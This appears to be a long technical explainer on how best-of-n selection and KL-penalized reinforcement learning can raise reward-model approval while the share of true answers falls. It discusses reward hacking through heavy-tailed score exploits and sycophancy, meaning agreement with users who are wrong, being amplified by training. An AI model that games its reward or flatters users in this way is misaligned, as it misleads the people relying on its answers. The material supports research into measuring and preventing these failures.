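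On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges shared fewer mistakes. Majority voting cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised that of correct ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, accuracy rose by 4.8 points. When there are many candidates, more judging helps if it raises the ratio of the correct answers' acceptance rate to the wrong answers' rate, and we can't tell whether it will from a judge's individual error rates.

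Another option is to use a finer scale. Dorner and colleagues had each scoring model score every answer from 0 to 10 five times and averaged the five scores. This breaks up ties at the top, but it improves accuracy only if the answers that come out ahead are true more often than the others in the tie.

### What has to be true for accuracy to fall

Accuracy stops rising in the exponential and top-mark examples, while in the power-law example it rises and then falls. The shape of the ROC curve explains the difference.

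The slope at any point on the curve is the corrected ratio of true to false answers at that score. If answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be true, the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as it moves away from the origin. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the curve is concave, accuracy never falls as n grows, whatever share of the answers is true. Accuracy can therefore fall only if the curve gets steeper somewhere, which means that some answers are less likely to be true than others with lower scores.

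When scores are normally distributed, a larger spread among false answers always produces this shape. False answers hold nearly all of the very highest scores, so the curve starts flat at the origin and must steepen later to reach the opposite corner. In the earlier example with a false spread of 1.2, the slope starts at zero, climbs to about 1.33 and then declines. If the true share in that example were 10% instead of 50%, accuracy could never exceed about 13% and would still fall toward zero at large n.

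The power-law curve also gets steeper, even though its two groups have equal spreads. Its slope is 1 at the origin and rises to 1.75 just above the lowest score a true answer can get. The scorer is therefore better at rejecting poor answers than at ranking excellent ones. A small group of very persuasive falsehoods can bend the curve in the same way, whatever the overall spreads.

A bend like this does not guarantee a fall, because best-of-n averages over a range of scores, which can smooth out a small dip in the curve.

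The share of answers that are true sets the accuracy that selection starts from and multiplies the odds that an answer is true by the same factor at every score. It does not affect the shape of the curve. Whether higher scores are better evidence of truth depends only on how the judge scores true and false answers.

### Why small batches do not predict large ones

The agreement at four answers in the table is an example of a general problem. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for any scorer whose accuracy does not tend to 100% and for any batch size and margin of error, there are two other scorers whose accuracy stays within that margin of the original's for every batch up to that size. As n grows further, the accuracy of one tends to zero and that of the other to 100%.

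The proof changes only the scores at the very top. As with the two scorers that disagreed only about the top 1 in 10,000 answers, the change has little effect in small batches but determines the result in large ones. As batches grow, accuracy goes to zero if a tiny fraction of the false answers is moved above every true one, and to 100% if a tiny fraction of the true answers is moved above every false one. If the fraction is 1 in 10,000 of all answers, tests at n = 100 would have to be precise to within a percentage point to detect either change.

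Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a fall in accuracy. But up to any chosen n, a scorer whose accuracy is about to level off can still look the same as one whose accuracy will reach 100%.

Dorner and colleagues looked for this behavior in models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, using MATH-500 and GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school mathematics problems. For each of a few questions, they drew 1,000 answers and had different models score them. On one GSM8K question, the scoring models gave almost identical accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. The differences matched the slopes of their ROC curves near the origin, as the theory predicts.

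The formula also predicted accuracy closely on these questions. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers estimated the ROC curves from the same 1,000 answers they used to simulate best-of-n.

The result for whole datasets is more useful to a developer. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote the answers, and two larger Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored them. On GSM8K, both scorers gave the same accuracy at small n, but a clear gap appeared as n grew. A developer who tested them only at small n would have seen no reason to choose the larger one.

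The theorem describes the worst case, and real scorers may behave more regularly over a modest range. Iyengar used pilots of two to six attempts to predict how often best-of-n would solve the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with up to 16 attempts. A simple curve fitted to the pilot results was off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. A forecast built from the distribution of scores was off by an average of 3.3 points, and it depended heavily on the upper tail. Replacing the observed tails with normal ones turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

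Going from six attempts to 16 is a much smaller step than going from 100 to 10,000. For larger steps, it is safer to measure accuracy at the n the system will use. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) treats the whole curve of accuracy against n as the thing to measure, and notes that the main cost is generating the answers, not checking which are correct.

### Questions where true answers are rare

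False answers can outnumber true ones by far more on some questions than a model's average accuracy suggests. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted 128 mathematics problems and was right 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. If only one in a thousand answers to such a problem is true, s would have to be 999 for a true answer to have an even chance of winning at large n.

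A stronger base model produces more true answers, but its remaining mistakes can be harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and used stricter tests to find wrong programs that the original tests had passed. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. If correct programs always pass, s falls from about 67 to about 3. GPT-4o still starts from much better odds, but selection improves them less.

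When true answers are rarer, an accepted answer is also less likely to be true. Suppose a checker accepts every true answer and 5% of false ones. If half of the base model's answers are true, about 5% of the accepted answers are false. That share rises to 31% if one answer in ten is true, and to 83% if one in a hundred is true.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, apply this reasoning to answers that a checker accepts only after many attempts. For any single question, an accepted answer is no more likely to be false on the hundredth attempt than on the first. But a long run of rejections suggests that true answers to that question are rare. Rao and colleagues proved that the expected share of false answers among those accepted rises with the number of attempts needed. They assumed that the checker accepts all true answers, that it makes errors at the same rate on every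 question, and that every level of difficulty is equally likely in advance.

To test the prediction, the researchers had the model Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program checked the final answers against the answer key. They grouped the problems by how soon an accepted solution appeared, leaving out those where every attempt up to that point had succeeded. Three mathematicians with doctorates then examined 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group.

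| Attempts before the group had both accepted and rejected solutions | Faulty, according to the mathematicians | Faulty, according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Faulty, according to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With only 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% probably isn't. The language models' checks showed the same upward trend but missed at least half of the faulty solutions that the mathematicians' rates imply. A developer who relied on those checks would notice that solutions accepted later are more often faulty, but would greatly underestimate how many are.

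All of these solutions matched the answer key, so many of those counted as faulty probably reached the listed answer through unsound reasoning. This makes the experiment better evidence about lucky guesses than about false final answers. The groups also contain different problems, and the checker may make more errors on harder ones. That would produce the same trend without the mechanism in the proof.

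In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "0" for 20% of the training problems and counted how often the model, this time Llama-3.1-8B, produced a solution that matched the false label. It did so 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. The training procedure then treated the matching solutions as examples to imitate.

Even without the deliberate errors, more attempts did not reliably improve training. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions, its average score on five mathematics tests was 21.7% with two attempts per problem and 20.7% with 16. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose slightly, from 56.7% with two attempts to 57.8% with 16.

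## How do reinforcement learning and the KL penalty change the outcome?

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on their size. The small average advantage of true answers therefore matters from the start. But stronger training puts more and more weight on the highest scores, so the share of true answers can again rise and then fall.

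### The ideal result of training

For a single question, the ideal result of KL-penalized training has an exact formula, provided that training can give each answer any probability at all. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from this formula in their study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users who are wrong:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

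Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), then divides it by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's answers, so that the probabilities still add up to one.

To see why this is the best possible model, solve the formula for r and put the result into the training objective. For any model π, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

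The first term on the right is the same for every π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other model does as well as π*.

If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7 when β = 1 and 7.4 when β = 0.5. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

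### How the true share changes

Let λ = 1/β, the selection strength. Adding up the new probabilities of all true answers, and then of all false ones, gives the new odds of truth:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda r}\mid\text{true}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda r}\mid\text{false}\right]}$$

The two averages in the second fraction are *exponential moments*. They depend mostly on the mean score in each group when λ is small, and almost entirely on a few very high-scoring answers when λ is large.

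A group with normally distributed scores has the exponential moment exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2). Training therefore multiplies the odds of truth by

$$\exp\!\left(\lambda\delta-\frac{\lambda^2(\sigma_F^2-\sigma_T^2)}{2}\right)$$

The average advantage δ is multiplied by λ, but the difference in spread is multiplied by λ². If false answers have the larger spread, even a small difference in spread outweighs δ when λ is large enough.

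In one of the earlier examples, half of the base model's answers are true, true answers have an average edge of 0.3, and the spread is 1 for true answers and 1.1 for false ones.

| β | True share | Average approval score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 51.4% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 54.9% | 1.26 |
| 0.70 | 55.3% | 1.73 |
| 0.35 | 50.0% | 3.31 |
| 0.20 | 24.5% | 5.87 |
| 0.10 | Under 0.1% | 12.10 |

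As β, the weight on the KL penalty, decreases, the true share rises to a peak of 55.3% at β = 0.70 and then falls, losing the whole gain by β = 0.35. The approval score keeps rising as β decreases, so a developer who watches only that score will not see the decline. A heavier penalty can stop training before the decline, but it cannot raise the true share above the peak.

For normal scores, the true share peaks at β = (σF² − σT²)/δ. Choosing that β requires knowing both spreads and the average edge, and these can vary by question. If false answers to another question have a spread of 1.05, its true share peaks at about 61% when β is 0.34. The same β lowers the true share to about 27% on a question where the false spread is 1.2. A developer who uses one β for all questions may therefore stop too early on some and too late on others.

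Hsu and colleagues found large differences of this kind between prompts in real scores. They drew 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and estimated how closely the top-scoring answers clustered near the maximum score.

There is another way to find the peak. Shapira and colleagues proved that, as λ increases, the true share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{d\lambda}=S(1-S)\,\delta_\lambda$$

where S is the current true share and δ_λ is the average edge among the answers of the model trained at strength λ. Accuracy rises as long as the trained model's own true answers outscore its own false ones on average. In the example, both groups average 1.73 at the peak. Training has raised the mean of the more variable false group faster, until it caught up.

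This suggests a practical check for questions with verifiable answers. A developer can sample the trained model's answers, mark which are true, and compare the average scores of the true and false answers. The check doesn't require estimating the upper tail, but it applies only to the next small increase in strength.

Hsu and colleagues also tested exponential weights without training. Their *soft best-of-n* draws n answers from the base model and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). As n grows, this approaches the ideal result of KL-penalized training. They tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers, using three base models and four reward models. As n increased from 1 to 1,024, accuracy typically improved and then declined, as it did with ordinary best-of-n.

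### The first small step

The formula for the true share also has a version that applies to any distribution of scores. Let g be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Shapira and colleagues proved that the change in the true share is

$$S_\beta-p=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

The covariance is positive when true answers have a higher exponential weight on average. When training is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

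$$S_\beta-p\;\approx\;\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta}{\beta}$$

So if the average edge is positive, weak enough training helps. In the example, this rule predicts a gain of 1.5 percentage points at β = 5, and the exact gain is 1.4.

For best-of-n, Shapira and colleagues proved a matching result in which powers of an answer's rank u replace the exponential of its score:

$$S_n-p=n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\,u^{\,n-1}\right)$$

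At n = 2 this reduces to the earlier formula, p(1−p)(2W−1). So the effect of weak training depends on the average advantage of true answers, while the effect of best-of-2 depends on their pairwise win rate.

Best-of-n selection and training with a KL penalty can even move the share of true answers in opposite directions at first. Suppose every true answer scores 1, while 60% of false answers score 1.1 and the other 40% score −1. False answers then average 0.26, which gives true answers an average advantage of 0.74. But a random true answer beats a random false one only 40% of the time. If half of the base model's answers are true, best-of-2 lowers the true share to 45%, while training with β = 1 raises it to about 58%.

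Training here raises the share of true answers by making the bad false answers much rarer, and a loss by a tenth of a point has little effect. That loss matters more as training gets stronger and β decreases. The true share falls back to 50% at a β of about 0.2 and keeps falling below that, because the ideal model increasingly concentrates on the answers that score 1.1.

The opposite can also happen, even when people usually prefer the truth. Shapira and colleagues considered a reward model that perfectly learns people's choices, where those choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The average edge then equals the average log-odds that people prefer the true answer when comparing one true and one false answer. In this average, a few strong preferences for false answers can outweigh many slight preferences for true ones.

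Suppose 80% of true answers beat any false answer in 75% of comparisons, and the remaining 20%, perhaps because they are hard to follow, win only 1% of the time. People then prefer the true answer in about 60% of comparisons, but the average edge is −0.04. Weak training would slightly lower the share of true answers. Best-of-2 would raise it by 15 percentage points if half the answers were true to begin with, because 80% of the true answers outscore every false one. Shapira and colleagues proved that the average edge can be negative at any preference rate below 100%.

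### Agreement with users who are wrong

Which answers training favors can also change as training gets stronger. In an example by Shapira and colleagues, answers that agree with a user's mistake always score 1, while answers that correct it usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Weak training favors agreement because its average score is higher, but strong training shifts toward correction because the highest-scoring answers are corrections.

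That reversal favors true answers, but a reversal can also favor false ones. Suppose true answers always score 1, while 90% of false answers score 0 and 10% score 3. With equal numbers of true and false answers to start, the true share peaks at 55% when β is about 2, then drops as β falls further, to 50% at about 1.07 and 15% at 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models give false answers a higher average score than true ones. They used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored them. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the mistake had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three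 reward models, regardless of size.

The researchers split the prompts into those where agreeing with a mistake had scored higher on average and those where it had scored lower, then had a different language model write new answers. Best-of-n made this model agree with mistakes more often in the first group and less often in the second. The model also agreed with mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

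The best-of-n result is the stronger evidence, because the researchers measured the average scores on separate answers before looking at the effect of selection. The comparison with the trained model covers only one finished model, so it cannot show how the effect depends on β. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles as well as different content, and the reward models may have scored answers higher just for their more encouraging style. The researchers did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded.

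### Comparing the two methods at the same KL cost

An n of 100 and a β of 0.35 are not on the same scale, but we can compare both methods by how far they move the answers' probabilities from those of the base model. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives a KL divergence of

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

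The formula gives a KL divergence of about 0.19 nats for best-of-2, 1.4 for best-of-10 and 3.6 for best-of-100. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound. The true divergence is lower when the base model often repeats the same answer, since an answer it already gives half of the time can at most double in probability. For such cases, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate that accounts for the selected answer's probability under the base model.

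In the example with a false spread of 1.1, best-of-n keeps slightly more true answers than training at the same KL cost.

| KL cost in nats | β | True share after training | n with about the same cost | True share after best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.70 | 55% | 7 | 57% |
| 4.5 | 0.35 | 50% | 250 | 53% |
| 14.6 | 0.20 | 24% | 6 million | 27% |

Training still produces higher average approval than best-of-n, because the ideal trained model has the highest average score possible at its KL divergence. In the first row, the trained model's answers average 1.73, compared with about 1.6 for best-of-7. The extra approval comes from putting more weight on extreme scores, where false answers are overrepresented. Training can do this because exp(r/β) grows without limit as the score r rises, whereas best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely.

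This order does not always hold. In the example where false answers score 1.1 or −1, training with the same KL divergence as best-of-2 raises the share of true answers, while best-of-2 lowers it.

The last row also shows that training can be much stronger than any practical form of best-of-n. Matching a β of 0.2 would take about six million answers to every question, even though 0.2 sounds no more extreme than 0.35.

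### Rewards that only pass or fail

If a checker gives each answer either 1 or 0, no answer can score far above the others. Dorner and colleagues proved that as β goes to zero, the ideal model gives the same answers as rejection sampling. It never gives an answer that fails, and it gives the passing answers in the same proportions as the base model. The true share then approaches

$$\frac{p\,T}{p\,T+(1-p)\,F}$$

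where T and F are the fractions of true and false answers that pass. Dorner and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding by other researchers, that training a model on its accepted answers can compete with reinforcement learning.

At any other strength, training multiplies the odds of truth by

$$\frac{1+T(e^{\lambda}-1)}{1+F(e^{\lambda}-1)}$$

If true answers pass more often than false ones, this factor keeps rising toward T/F as β falls. With one correct answer in ten and the acceptance rates of the language-model judges in Iyengar's analysis, ideal training raises the true share to about 13% at β = 1 and almost to the earlier 17% limit at β = 0.2.

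In the ideal case, pass/fail rewards therefore remove the decline as long as the checker keeps accepting true answers more often than false ones, but the ceiling remains. If false answers pass more often on some question, every increase in strength lowers the share of true answers on that question.

### When extreme scores are common

So far, we have assumed that Z is finite, but it can be infinite. With the exponential scores from the earlier example, where one answer in ten was true, Z is finite only if β is above 1. As β falls toward 1, the share of true answers approaches 13%, the same limit as for best-of-n. With the power-law scores, Z is infinite for every β, so no ideal model exists.

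*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes that case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats an answer's score as the sum of its true quality and an error, and examines whether a KL penalty can keep the error from dominating the score.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores have a heavy tail, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. To construct such a model, they choose a very high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average score by at least about c, because answers above the threshold score more than t. In a heavy tail, such answers are common enough that making them this much more likely adds very little KL divergence.

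The power-law scores average 1. If a model scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, its average score rises to about 16 with a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats. If it instead scores above 100,000 in 0.01% of its answers, the average is again about 16, but the KL divergence falls to 0.002 nats. With exponential scores, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Most of such a model's answers hardly differ from the base model's, so its share of true answers hardly changes either. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic because approval rises sharply while quality is no better than before training, which can happen without the share of true answers falling.

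Light tails rule this out, since a limit on the KL divergence then also limits the average score. Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average quality of the ideal model's answers grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero, provided that quality and error both have light tails, the error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The equivalent for true and false answers is the case where both have normally distributed scores with equal spreads. Training then multiplies the odds of truth by exp(λδ), and the true share approaches 100% as the penalty goes to zero.

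To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments) and, for Starling, another 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal in most cases. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens look nothing like a real base model's answers.

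Random sampling rarely produces answers with extremely high scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. If a model gave the best sequence they found as 1% of its answers, its KL divergence from the base model would be about 13 nats, the same as for best-of-n with 1.7 million answers, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. This is strong evidence that sequences of the kind the search could find can't raise the average score much at a small KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both reward models are small.

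### Light tails are not enough

The finding of light tails seems hard to reconcile with the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the score fell because errors depend on quality. Their hopeful result assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they say real reward models seem to violate that assumption.

They give an example with no heavy tails and no bias at any level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for very good and very bad answers, but for those of middling quality, between −1 and 1, it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, so selecting harder cannot raise average quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the middling answers need less luck to reach a high score.)

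The same applies when true and false answers have different spreads. In the main example, the scores have light tails within each group and when combined, but the share of true answers still falls toward zero. A developer who finds that scores look normal has ruled out an exploit that raises the score with little KL penalty, but the share of true answers can still fall.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines how much the assumption of independence matters. It shows that normally distributed errors do little damage in a simple model where the score is the goal plus an error. But if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, higher scores are associated with worse results among the top-scoring options.

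*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the error to depend on the goal. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher scores improves the goal without limit, whatever the correlation between them. Under joint normality, the error's average can change with the goal, but its spread around that average stays the same. The result therefore doesn't cover the case in which worse answers get more variable scores.

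In their other example, the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest, so selecting for high scores drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error has a lighter tail, because in this example a lighter tail links very large errors even more closely to bad results. Tail thickness alone is therefore not enough to predict how bad the outcome will be.

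### How real training differs

The ideal formula describes a perfectly flexible model trained to completion. Shapira and colleagues note that real training only approximates this, because models have limited capacity and developers have limited computing power.

Stopping early has a simple effect in one idealized version of training. Suppose each update multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and the KL penalty then pulls the model part of the way back toward the base model. After k updates, the result has the same form as the ideal model, but with selection strength

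$$\lambda_k=\frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^k}{\beta}$$

This starts at zero and climbs toward 1/β, so stopping early has the same effect as a heavier penalty. With β = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the true share in the main example peaks after about 17 updates, returns to 50% after about 42, and then declines toward 24.5%.

If developers leave out the KL penalty, the strength is ηk and keeps growing for as long as training continues. In the same example, the true share peaks after about 14 updates and eventually approaches zero instead of leveling off at 24.5%. Developers then have to limit the strength by choosing when to stop training, instead of by setting β.

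Real training differs from the ideal formula because its updates are based only on answers the model generates. The formula raises the probability of a high-scoring answer even if the base model would give it only once in a billion attempts. In real training, the model will probably never generate that answer unless earlier updates have made it more likely. Training may therefore miss some persuasive falsehoods and some excellent true answers.

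Training can also go further than the formula in places. All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one confident answer can make the model sound more confident everywhere. It may then give answers that the base model hardly ever gave. Gao and colleagues suspected that answers of this kind caused the fall in gold score. Spreads measured on the base model's answers may be a poor guide to these rare answers.

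Developers also often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this protects quality when errors have a heavy tail. They imagine a model that can vary how good its ordinary answers are, how often it exploits an error in the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. With a fixed KL divergence, it can score higher by making the exploits more extreme while either using them less often or letting its ordinary answers get worse. Once exploits provide most of the score, worse ordinary answers lower it less than rarer exploits would. This argument is about a toy model, and they did not test it by training a model.

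Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on heavy-tailed scores in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They created the heavy tails artificially because common open reward models appear to have light tails. A small reward model scored the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and the researchers raised the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004.

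Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 and trained for up to 1,500 steps, testing the model on 128 new prompts every ten steps. They also scored its answers with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. As the trained model moved away from the base model, the score it was trained on generally kept rising, but the stronger reward model's score rose at first and then collapsed. They attribute this to occasional extreme scores that dominate the updates and cause abrupt changes, which a KL penalty does not penalize enough.

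The second opinion came from another reward model, so the experiment does not show whether the answers became more or less true. But it does isolate the effect of the size of the scores, because raising them to a power in this way never changes their order. Best-of-n would have returned the same answers before and after the change.

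## Do the scores of false answers vary more in practice?

In the earlier examples, accuracy fell at large n mostly because the scores of false answers varied more than those of true answers. Yano and colleagues checked whether real reward models score answers this way. They used an existing collection of 2,878 pairs, each matching a problem with a language model that had answered it 10,000 times. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, so a program can check which answers are correct. Six public reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, then scored every answer.

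True answers had the higher mean score in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of cases, true answers had the higher mean and false answers had the larger variance (the square of the spread). The reverse occurred in 1.4% of cases. True answers had both the higher mean and the larger variance in 18.1%, and false answers had both in 9.7%.

| Higher mean | Larger variance | Share of cases | Accuracy as n grows, if scores are normal |
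|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 70.8% | Rise, then decline |
| True | True | 18.1% | Steady improvement |
| False | False | 9.7% | Steady decline |
| False | True | 1.4% | Fall, then recovery |

The scores of false answers therefore had the larger variance in about 80% of cases. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy in all those cases would eventually fall toward zero.

### How soon should false answers catch up?

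Yano and colleagues also give summary figures for each reward model on three sets of answers: Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K and to MATH (competition problems), and the older Pythia-12B's answers to MATH. The table below shows six of the 18 rows. The last column gives the crossover n*, calculated from the rounded figures with the earlier formula.

| Reward model and answers | Mean, true | Mean, false | Variance, true | Variance, false | n* |
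|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, GSM8K, Llama | −2.8 | −4.0 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 22 |
| RAMO, MATH, Llama | −2.1 | −3.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4 |
| RAMO, MATH, Pythia | −5.4 | −7.3 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 38 |
| Skywork Llama-8B, MATH, Llama | 18 | 11 | 53 | 74 | About a million |
| Skywork Qwen-8B, MATH, Pythia | −0.78 | −5.2 | 19 | 20 | Far beyond a trillion |
| Skywork Qwen-4B, MATH, Llama | 17 | 11 | 35 | 22 | None |

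In the first row, the means differ by 1.2, and the spreads are the square roots of the variances, 0.700 and 1.183. The formula gives

$$n^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{1.2^2}{2\,(1.183-0.700)^2}\right)\approx 22$$

The more accurate version, which compares typical maxima, puts the tie at about 150 answers in each group.

False answers have the larger variance in 16 of the 18 rows, but the formula gives a crossover of a few hundred answers or fewer in only nine of them. In the other seven the crossover is in the tens of thousands or higher, and in five of those, including four for Pythia's answers, it is far beyond a trillion. So even if the normal model were right, the extra variance would often be too small to matter at any n a developer would use.

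### Very bad answers or very convincing ones?

A larger variance does not help false answers win if it comes from very low scores, as in the earlier case of judges who catch half of the errors. Some of the variance could come from answers that break off halfway, for example.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and it is negative when the longer tail is on the low side. False scores had negative skewness in 12 of the 18 rows, so very bad answers probably account for part of their variance. But true scores had negative skewness in 14 rows. For RAMO on GSM8K, skewness was −1.1 for true answers and −0.97 for false ones, so false scores were no more lopsided there, and they probably still spread further above their mean than true scores did above theirs.

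Even so, the skew changes the prediction, because it shortens both upper tails and makes it harder for false answers to overcome the 1.2-point gap between the means. With 1,000 answers in each group and normally distributed scores, the highest-scoring false answer is typically about 0.3 points ahead of the highest-scoring true one. If the scores instead follow mirrored gamma distributions, lopsided curves that can match each group's measured mean, variance and skewness, the highest-scoring true answer is about 0.2 points ahead. Other curves would also fit the published figures, so this doesn't show that the highest-scoring answer will be true, but it does show that the means and variances alone are not enough to predict whether it will be.

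The formula can also overestimate n*. For Pythia's answers, four of the six reward models gave positively skewed scores to false answers. In the Skywork Qwen-8B row, n* is so large because the variances are almost equal. But the upper tail was 1.3 times as long as the lower tail for false answers and only 0.88 times as long for true ones, so false answers could catch up far sooner than the formula predicts.

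Yano and colleagues fitted several kinds of distribution, including the normal curve, to the scores of Pythia's answers and applied a standard test of fit, with mixed results. The normal curve passed the test for false answers on 45% of problems with the best-fitting Skywork model but on only about 5% with RAMO. Allowing the curve to be lopsided raised the pass rate for Skywork Qwen-8B from 9% to 41%. Many fits still failed, and a test of the whole distribution depends mostly on its middle, where most of the answers are.

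### What happened to accuracy

The collection also allows a check that assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. Yano and colleagues drew n answers from each pool of 10,000, kept the highest-scoring one and repeated this 1,000 times. They report accuracy for all cases and, separately, for those where accuracy falls as n grows. The table gives the figures for four of the reward models.

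| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Falling cases, n = 32 | Falling cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI's RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Over all cases, every doubling of n from 32 to 8,192 raised accuracy for all four models. The gains were small, about half a percentage point per doubling, but accuracy did not show the decline that the normal model predicts for four cases in five. This may be partly because the crossover often lies beyond 8,192 answers. The skew also delays or prevents the crossover in some cases, and gains on some problems can hide losses on others.

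The collapse in the falling cases is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because the researchers chose those cases because their accuracy fell. They would show falling accuracy whatever the cause.

The size of the pools makes this worse. If answers are drawn without replacement, a batch of 8,192 includes the pool's best-scoring answer 82% of the time, so accuracy at that n depends mostly on whether that one answer is true.

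Suppose the scores contained no information and 16% of the answers to every problem were true. The top-scoring answer would be false on 84% of the problems. On those problems, accuracy would fall as n grew, because the system would return that false answer more often. On the remaining 16%, accuracy would climb toward 100%, and the overall average would stay at 16%. Someone who picked out the problems with falling accuracy would see the curve in the last column below.

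| n | Measured in the falling cases, Skywork Qwen-1.7B | Calculated for worthless scores |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| 1,024 | 15.1% | 14.4% |
| 2,048 | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| 4,096 | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 8,192 | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The match is so close that the collapse for this reward model is almost no evidence about whether persuasive falsehoods dominate the upper tail. The reward model still has some value, since overall accuracy rises, and some of the falling cases may be real. For Skywork Qwen-4B, the measured fall is much smaller than the same calculation would give. A fair test would use one half of each pool to identify the risky cases, either by the means and variances of their scores or by whether their top-scoring answers are true, and then measure accuracy on the other half.

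### Where other researchers found a decline

Gui and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a public data set with 32 answers per question. Thirteen reward models scored answers on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and short Python programs. The top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than the answers as a whole in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them on the Python task.

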